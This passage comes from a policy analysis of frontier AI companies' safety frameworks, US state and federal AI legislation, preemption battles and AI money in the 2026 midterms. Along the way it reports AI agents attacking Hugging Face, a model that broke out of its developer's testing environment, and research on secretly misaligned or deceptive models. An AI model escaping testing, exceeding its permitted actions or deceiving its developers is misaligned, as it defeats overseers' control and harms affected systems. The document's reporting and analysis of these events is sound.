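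OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a comparable one. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The revision also removed persuasion from the list of tracked dangers, so OpenAI would handle political manipulation through its terms of service instead.

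Google DeepMind's first framework was more tentative than the other two, so it had less to withdraw, but the company has "effectively voided" its earlier pause commitments, according to the Future of Life Institute. It has added a good deal on other subjects. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the latest version raises the security standard for models that people could misuse, to cover threats from insiders and well-resourced groups without state backing. The same analysis calls the new governance section "thin" and finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment.

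Clauses about rivals can weaken standards even if every company obeys its own rules. Suppose several companies each allow a new model to add up to 10 percent to the risk from models already on the market. Each release then raises the baseline for the next one. After six releases that each add the full 10 percent, the total risk is 77 percent higher.

All three companies still make a weaker version of the promise to stop under the EU Code of Practice, where they have agreed not to proceed with a model if they judge its risk unacceptable. American law provides only limited backing for the promise, because companies have begun to separate their legal documents from their voluntary ones. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it complies with California's SB 53 and the EU Code. OpenAI says there that its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what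 the law requires. Anthropic's policy likewise leaves the requirements of SB 53 to "separate compliance frameworks." If SB 53's duty to follow a published framework covers only the compliance document, the better-known policy may remain voluntary.

### When the test no longer gives an answer

The other weakness of the early if-then commitments was their assumption that a test would show fairly clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic had difficulty with this testing from the start. After one year, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, left standard techniques out of some tests, and not designed one set to provide the safety margin it had promised. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal and extended the interval between rounds from three months to six.

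In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI that could automate AI research. But it wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published the rewritten policy.

The current definition is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI has doubled the pace of progress. If a normal year of progress improved models as much as nine times more computing power would, doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, equivalent to 81 (nine times nine) times more computing power. A company cannot easily measure this, and it has to separate the acceleration due to AI from that due to new staff or more chips.

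Anthropic argues the case for safety in writing instead of relying on a pass-or-fail result. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes about 60 pages to whether the company's models could be secretly misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developer did not intend. It also discusses models the company had not released. Anthropic allows outside experts to review such reports, and since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, has had the power to approve the reviewers. The public now learns far more about Anthropic's reasoning than it did in 2023, but can no longer predict from that reasoning when the company would stop.

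### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts graded the nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. Each area's grade is the average of the grades from the experts who assessed it. The overall grade is the average of the six area grades, on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

| Company | Overall | Score | Safety framework | Existential safety |
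|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The three leaders do much better on written frameworks than on existential safety, which suggests that a framework can be detailed without a credible plan for the danger that most concerns the AI safety community.

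The panel also found that no company had run a controlled trial with human participants on the flagship model it assessed, although such a trial had helped persuade Anthropic to strengthen its protections in 2025. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using the model widely before some outside testing finished. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

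The grades are informed opinions rather than measurements. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, and one panelist founded Encode, a sponsor of SB 53. The experts could weigh indicators as they liked, and they had to take companies' statements as true. The ranking is still useful because the same method applied to every company, and a rater with these views had a strong incentive to notice broken promises.

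Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit, used a more mechanical method, checking twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51 percent, so most could have improved greatly by adopting practices already in use. These figures date from December 2025, before Anthropic and Google DeepMind revised their policies.

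The scores are low partly because the companies were held to a hard standard, one that nuclear engineers have had decades to develop. But one finding does not depend on that comparison: every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. Many also used phrases such as "as appropriate" for major decisions, which makes a breach hard to prove.

### Has a framework ever stopped a release?

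No public evidence shows that a framework has permanently stopped a release the company otherwise wanted. Companies have delayed or restricted several releases, but their frameworks were more responsible for some of these decisions than for others.

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of a model with publicly downloadable weights. Altman wrote that the company needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas," because it could not take the weights back once they were public. Researchers then trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that it stayed below the "high" risk level in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI released it on August 5, about three weeks late. The framework provided the standard for deciding whether to release the model, but OpenAI might have delayed the release without it.

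Anthropic made a larger sacrifice in April 2026, when it gave Mythos only to selected organizations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws, and it identified thousands of them in nearly every major operating system and browser, sometimes for less than $50 a run. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, to the public, but the Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days.

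Mythos is the best example of a company holding back a model it could have sold widely, but it is a poor example of an if-then commitment. The thresholds in Anthropic's policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not hacking, so Anthropic made the decision on the merits when the danger appeared. This reflects well on its judgment, and perhaps on the influence of the AI safety community inside the company, but it gives outsiders no assurance that Anthropic will decide the same way next time.

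OpenAI provided a closer match in August. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it found preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that for two weeks the company stopped training its latest models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from rewards. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold and delayed many other experiments until they met stricter security rules. Monitoring now used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

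The delay of OpenAI's Astra model is the strongest evidence that a framework can slow a company down. The 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for "critical" models even during development. On August 7, when the company decided that Astra might have reached that level, it extended monitoring to every use of the model with software tools. But an embarrassing accident that had already alarmed regulators also contributed to the delay. The framework had failed to prevent that accident, and OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework." The public was using Astra by November.

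That month Anthropic announced it had activated part of its own policy, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Activation no longer implies a pause, even for automated AI research, for which the policy calls for security projects, fuller records of AI development and outside review of the company's reports.

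Two resignations in the autumn raised doubts about the people behind the safety frameworks. In one of them, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but judged current models to be low-risk. Hubinger's two judgments can both be true. Companies use frameworks to assess the models they have now, while Coxon objected to where the competition is heading.

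David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken," according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary, and the events of August support its claim about slowing down. Robinson's resignation still damages frameworks more than the other one does, because outsiders depend on those reports to learn whether OpenAI has kept its promises. Neither resignation proves that a company violated its framework, but they suggest that compliance with a framework did not reassure some of the people who knew the most about it.

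### Limits for every company at once

If no company will stop alone, they could agree to stop together. In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of a joint slowdown or pause, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support one. The Future of Life Institute noted that well-funded companies in several countries, including China, would have to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. Nobody had defined what would start or end a pause.

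On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal, that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The proposal is an if-then commitment for the whole industry, which would remove a laboratory's excuse for continuing because a rival might. It also revives the limit on the growth of frontier capability that Altman and colleagues suggested in May 2023.

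OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is roughly as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, and a better model might have a perplexity of 6. The measure is easy to compute and gives a single number that companies could compare, whereas thresholds for dangerous capabilities require months of argument.

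Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its prediction of text. This objection is strong because OpenAI had counted frontier reinforcement learning among its highest-risk activities in August. A limit on perplexity alone could shift effort into training that OpenAI had just paused.

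Anthropic intends to publish a policy on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). But a better measure would not settle who decides whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Anthropic says in its current policy that third parties should probably make that decision for all frontier developers, possibly through national regulation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later proposed principles for such legislation in November's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

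## Washington's attempts to override the states

Amodei's principles are meant for a national law, which Congress has yet to pass. Since 2025, the debate over AI in Congress has mostly been about whether to stop the states from regulating it. This has been the greatest threat to the laws of California, New York and Illinois, because a single act of Congress could override all three.

Congress can override state laws through preemption or a moratorium, which the Center for American Progress (2025) distinguishes. Under preemption, a federal statute replaces state statutes on the same subject, because the Constitution's supremacy clause ranks federal law above state law. A moratorium temporarily suspends the states' authority and need not put any federal rule in its place. If Congress replaced SB 53 with a similar federal law, covered developers would still have to publish their safety frameworks,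 whereas under a moratorium they could take them off their websites.

### Two defeats in 2025

House Republicans made the first attempt in spring 2025, when they added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's tax and spending package. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the moratorium would have covered laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but not laws that made AI easier to adopt. SB 53 was still a small bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, so the moratorium would have blocked the main state safety laws before they were enacted.

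After the House passed the package, Republicans in the Senate used budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Byrd rule bars provisions from such bills if their effect on the budget is merely incidental, so senators tied the moratorium to extra money for BEAD, a federal program that helps states build broadband networks. Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted in Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, called the money "a fig leaf to try to get by the Byrd rule."

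Negotiators also cut the moratorium from ten years to five. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then forced a vote on removing it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to do so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, since even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed.

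Cruz and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, soon tried again, this time through the annual defense bill, which members of Congress are reluctant to vote down. Whitford (2025) reported in *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states* that state officials from both parties warned in November that they would resist. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, said that preemption without a federal standard would be "legislative malpractice." In early December Scalise gave up, conceding that the defense bill wasn't the "best place" for preemption.

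Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argues that both attempts failed because they offered no meaningful federal rules in exchange. The proposals that got a more serious hearing in 2026 all included some, which fits this argument. The argument also means that the AI safety community can't take all the credit for the defeats. Many of the state officials who objected were defending their right to pass laws on children, consumers or elections, and had no particular interest in catastrophic risk.

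### The executive order of December 2025

Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an order of December 11, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the president made a "minimally burdensome" national framework official policy and gave federal agencies several ways to put pressure on states:

- The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
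- The Commerce Department had 90 days to name the most onerous state laws and to make the states that had them ineligible for part of their BEAD money.
- Other agencies had to consider withholding grants from states unless they refrained from passing such laws or agreed not to enforce them.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

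None of these steps cancels a state law. The supremacy clause gives the Constitution, treaties and federal laws priority over state law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, and it can displace state law only where Congress has already given the president or an agency that power. If California sued Halden for not publishing a framework, Halden would have to show that SB 53 conflicts with the Constitution, a federal statute or a valid federal regulation. Citing the order would not be a defense. The White House evidently understood this, because the order also directed two advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress.

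The task force therefore has to persuade judges. One argument in the order is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on pork from pigs raised in other states. The order also targets laws that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The First Amendment argument is the more serious threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which consist largely of disclosure requirements. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated content. California could answer that a safety framework describes a product's hazards, as a drug label does, and doesn't force a company to take a position on a political controversy.

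The FCC's part looks weaker, because Congress gave the commission authority over communications by wire and radio. A rule on how developers test for biological risk would require a very broad reading of that authority and would probably face a court challenge itself.

Under the funding threat, a state can lose money even if its law is valid. But Congress created the BEAD program and set its terms, so the order could restrict the money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law." The restriction also applied only to funds that states would not spend on building networks.

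The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The order had cited that law as an example of states forcing models to produce false results. A ruling against it would not necessarily help a developer avoid SB 53, because Colorado's law concerns unfair treatment by AI systems.

The order also did not deter other states from passing safety laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order. SB 53 took effect on schedule two weeks later, and Illinois enacted its audit requirement the following July.

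On March 20, 2026, the White House published the framework for Congress that the order had promised. In it, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens," according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird counted seven recommendations, the first of which was to preempt state laws on AI development. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* notes that the framework was a non-binding list with no instructions for federal agencies.

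Two days earlier, Blackburn had released a draft called the Trump America AI Act. Alston & Bird found it generally in line with the White House's priorities, though it differed on copyright and developers' liability. Blackburn, who had killed the moratorium, was therefore willing to discuss a national law. The 99 to 1 vote had rejected one particular bargain, and states could not assume from it that Congress would leave their laws alone.

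### After Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, the model it restricted because of its hacking ability. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" afterwards, most visible among senior Trump officials, who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks and trying to preempt state safety laws.

The White House began to consider an order requiring government testing and approval before companies could release some models. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to Trump, said on Fox Business that future models might reach the public only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug," as quoted by the advocacy group Encode. Such an order would have come close to the licensing that Altman proposed in 2023 and gone far beyond the Biden order's reporting requirement.

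The industry objected, and Trump called off a signing ceremony in May at the last minute. He told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it" (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). On June 2 he signed a narrower order, which directed agencies to design a voluntary framework by August 1 for developers to engage with the government before releasing a model (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, Latham & Watkins, 2026).

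The order has the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency develop benchmarks that determine which models it covers. A developer can then give the government access to a model up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners," Roll Call (2026) reported. The developer can help choose those partners so that, for example, operators of critical infrastructure can repair their systems early. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) writes that the reviews can build on tests CAISI already runs under its agreements with developers. The order prohibits turning any of this into mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to an analysis on Mondaq.

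The June order fails the force test and is weaker than the Biden order, which obliged developers to hand over their test results. But it shows that the administration had stopped treating catastrophic risk as a Democratic invention. After the attacks by OpenAI's agents that summer, the White House created a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. At its first meeting, in October, the group commissioned a report on the risks from hacking, biology and loss of control, and told the official Emil Michael to set up a way to report incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). But state law remained the only American source of binding duties written specifically for frontier developers.

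### The Great American AI Act

Two days after the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Unlike the 2025 attempts, it offered federal safety rules in exchange for preemption.

Most of those rules came from the states. Under the draft, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, and frontier developers would have to report on each new model. Companies would have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within the same deadlines as under California's SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum found that an incident would not have to cause actual harm to be reportable, which would close the largest gap in SB 53. But the draft left out SB 53's rule on models that deceive their developers.

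The audit requirement went further than the one in Illinois. A large developer would have to hire a federally licensed verification organization within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The organization would check compliance and assess whether the developer was doing enough about catastrophic risk, so unlike an Illinois auditor, it could report that Halden's promises were inadequate.

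In return, states could not keep or enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. General laws and laws on how people use or deploy AI would survive. A state law requiring companion chatbots to remind children that they are talking to a machine would probably survive as a rule on deployment. A law requiring companies to train their models differently before release would arguably regulate development, and a court would have to decide.

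Trahan's office released a document listing the state laws that the draft would preempt, including part of a California law on watermarking and another California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized." Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) observed that the draft made no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it. Either way, California could no longer enforce SB 53, though a federal law would contain many of the same duties.

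Safety advocates were divided. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. His group had already run advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's attention to loss of control but did not think it justified preempting the states. Bullock judged the draft the best federal frontier safety framework anyone had proposed, but still "net-negative as written" because it would displace so much state law.

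Anton Leicht, by contrast, argued that the bill would start to build the federal capacity needed to govern AI. Hashim added in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that waiting for a Democratic Congress to write a better bill would mean losing time.

This disagreement depends mainly on how much time is available, but that doesn't clearly favor either side. Someone who expects dangerous AI within two years has a strong reason to want federal auditors at work immediately. But the three-year ban would have kept states from responding to a new danger during those same years, and state laws had been improving quickly. Illinois had added audits less than a year after California dropped them. Leicht's position is more persuasive if Congress would otherwise pass nothing, and Carson's is more persuasive if Congress would soon pass something without the ban.

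The draft stalled because House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the midterm elections, and because Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical as well.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, in the week the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face, the same sponsors introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), co-sponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited a model that had broken out of its developer's testing environment as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors."

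The bill has three tiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report new models and disclose critical safety incidents. A *large* developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and undergo an annual audit. A *very large* developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, must retain a licensed verification organization for continuous assessment. Because the tiers depend partly on spending, the bill would cover well-funded laboratories that earn too little to face the full duties in California and New York.

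A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which no American state has done. The under secretary could, for example, require a fixed period of outside testing and reject a promise to test "where appropriate." Penalties would also be higher. If Halden released a model without the outside test its framework called for and completed the test 60 days later, it could owe up to $60 million, based on a maximum of $1 million per day. Under SB 53, the same violation would cost it at most $1 million.

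The verifiers of very large developers would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard doesn't depend on the company's promises, but it may be lenient. A model with a 1 percent chance of helping someone kill 5,000 people has an expected loss of 50 lives. If the model also speeds up medical research, its developer could plausibly argue that it will save more lives than that. Most safety regulators would not accept such a trade for a nuclear plant. How strict the standard is in practice would depend largely on how the verifiers treated unlikely disasters.

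The bill's strongest provision would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable after a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. No state law in force gives an official this power. Such an order would amount to a temporary version of the pause the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. The provision would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on these grounds, so it would replace the informal requests the White House made to companies in 2026.

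In exchange, the bill includes a preemption clause that covers fewer subjects than the June draft's but may last longer, since Trahan's summary mentions no expiry date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. "New" could mean created after the federal act, in which case SB 53 would survive and only later bills such as California's AB 1 would be barred. It could also mean anything beyond the federal obligations, in which case the existing state laws would be preempted too. The sponsors seem to intend the second meaning, since the summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

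The table follows that reading.

| State provision | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework (all three states) | Copied; state version void for three years | Copied, with federal minimum requirements; state version void |
| Incident reports (all three) | Copied with California's deadlines; harm not needed, deception left out | Copied; includes theft of weights, loss of control and deception |
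| Annual audit (Illinois) | Replaced by a stricter check every six months | Copied; continuous checks added for the largest developers |
| Registration (New York, Illinois) | Not copied | Copied |
| Whistleblower protection (California, Illinois) | Copied without the internal anonymous channel | Not copied; state protections would probably survive |
| Power to add reporting duties (New York's DIGIT) | Suspended for three years | Void; the under secretary writes the rules |
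| Training data summaries (California) | Void for three years | Probably survives, since it does not concern catastrophic risk |

The FRONTIER Act would be stricter on companies than any of the three state laws. States would lose the ability to go further, although their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue under the federal act. If the act passed in this form, it would override the California, New York and Illinois laws but keep most of their content.

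Congress did not vote on the bill before the elections. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the window for action was "essentially shut" by mid-September. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still negotiating a separate safety bill, which IAPP attributed largely to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. A year earlier, Cruz had wanted to stop states from regulating AI. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the senators were still far from a deal in October, and that some Democrats feared Republicans would push through a bill of their choosing between the elections and the start of the new Congress.

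On December 1 Trahan announced a stronger version of the FRONTIER Act. It would give independent evaluators permanent access inside the largest laboratories, require companies to report near misses, and let the government order specific corrections or pause a model if its developer fails to deal with a catastrophic risk (Trahan, 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). Trahan wrote that the provisions that "once felt like the best we could hope for" had become the minimum. H.R. 9925 lapses when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

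### Campaign money and the midterms

While Congress debated preemption, two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, tried to influence who would be elected to it. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman together gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Both networks depend on money from the AI industry, so the contest is not simply between "industry" and "safety". The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the elections.

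AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The biggest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, was running. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He finished second to Micah Lasher.

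The industry network had shown that sponsoring a safety law could attract millions of dollars in opposition, which might frighten other legislators. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future therefore helped to defeat one critic, but another won. The result is also weak evidence for the power of safety money, because Public First spent nearly twice as much as its rival and lost.

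Spending slowed after that race. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, more than two-fifths of it on Bores. By late October, only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The campaign finance observers Sledge interviewed thought the groups had realized how much voters disliked data centers and AI. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected, and in October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

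The industry's largest spending on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 to 46.7 percent. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future had about $20 million left of an initial fund of around $100 million. On election night, voters also sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

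Democrats won both houses of Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits opposition to data centers with helping in key races. But candidates' results followed party lines more closely than AI money. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future supported the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who won, while Public First spent $857,426 on the losing Republican. In Montana, the Republican backed by Leading the Future lost. Most Republicans backed by either network lost, which a good year for Democrats explains better than voters' views on AI safety.

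### Forecasts for 2027

The morning after the vote, Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI policy publication Transformer, predicted that Congress would pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027 (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026). Hashim expected the bill to set strict standards, require testing and approval for the most capable models, and preempt less state law. Hashim conceded that AI had not decided most people's votes, but thought that Democrats would have less need to compromise with large majorities, and that both parties would fear industry money less after it had failed.

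Hashim overstated the evidence in writing that safety PACs "won big" and that Leading the Future had played in only one competitive race. Sataua's list of the most competitive races includes others where Leading the Future spent money, and some that Public First's candidates lost. The political argument is sounder, because Democrats who campaigned against the AI industry have little reason to give it a moratorium on state AI laws. Preemption without federal rules therefore looks much less likely than in 2025.

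In *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy*, a discussion published by Hendrix (2026), Robert Weissman of Public Citizen recalled that the opening for regulation after ChatGPT's release had lasted about six months. He saw another opening but called its outcome "very much up for grabs." Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society expected every faction to claim that it was restraining the technology companies while backing very different policies. A Congress that responds mainly to anger about electricity bills could restrict data centers and leave frontier models alone. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, though a federal standard is possible.

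The seat projections are also a reason for caution. Hashim's early projection gave Democrats up to 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. With 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, which is realistic after the bipartisan drafts of 2026. But Trump could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Even with that many seats, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. A strong bill in early 2027 therefore depends largely on Trump, who dropped mandatory testing in May 2026 after technology executives complained. He may have changed since then, as Hashim suggests, but he could demand broad preemption in return for his signature. Democrats would then have to decide how much of the state laws to give up for a federal one.

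## Who brought these rules about

Advocates, companies and worried legislators all helped to shape the state laws that Congress may bargain over in 2027. The fourth test, cause, is whether a rule would have been absent or weaker without the AI safety community. There are four main explanations for the rules, and each leads to different expectations.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right |
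|---|---|
| Advocacy | Rules appear where advocates wrote or sponsored a bill, and include duties that companies resisted |
| Company preference for a light, uniform standard | Rules resemble each other, add little to existing practice and lose whatever large developers oppose |
| Frightening events and capabilities | Rules follow soon after an incident or a leap in capability |
| Public opinion | Rules deal with the dangers voters care about most, and change when opinion changes |

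All four explanations can be true of one law. An advocate may write a bill, a company may then weaken it, an accident may prompt legislators to pass it, and voters may protect it from repeal. It therefore helps to ask separately who supplied the text, who decided how much of it remained, and why legislators acted when they did.

### The sponsors of SB 53

In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that proposes the bill or helps write it, then organizes support. SB 53's three sponsors were Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The first two clearly belong to the AI safety community, while the third works mainly on economic inequality. Encode, founded by Sneha Revanur, had also co-sponsored SB 1047, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, previously worked at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

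Encode's *Donate* page lists the Future of Life Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more general foundations among its funders. Encode refuses money from corporations and executives at frontier AI companies, but accepts it from those companies' ordinary employees. Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* found two grants in Encode's 2024 tax documents, $125,000 from Hopelab, part of Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic network, and $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation. The Secure AI Project's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, according to Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest funder of AI safety work.

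The newspaper treats these links as a sign that the left is behind AI regulation in Republican states. Encode says it is nonpartisan, and it has promoted both the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and the Democrat Pete Buttigieg. The amounts matter more to the question of cause than the donors' politics. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft together spent $50 million lobbying the federal government between January and September 2025, according to a count by the watchdog Issue One cited in Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. That is more than 200 times the two grants. The comparison is rough, because the companies also lobby on taxes and antitrust and Encode has other donors, but SB 53's sponsors are unlikely to have won by outspending anyone.

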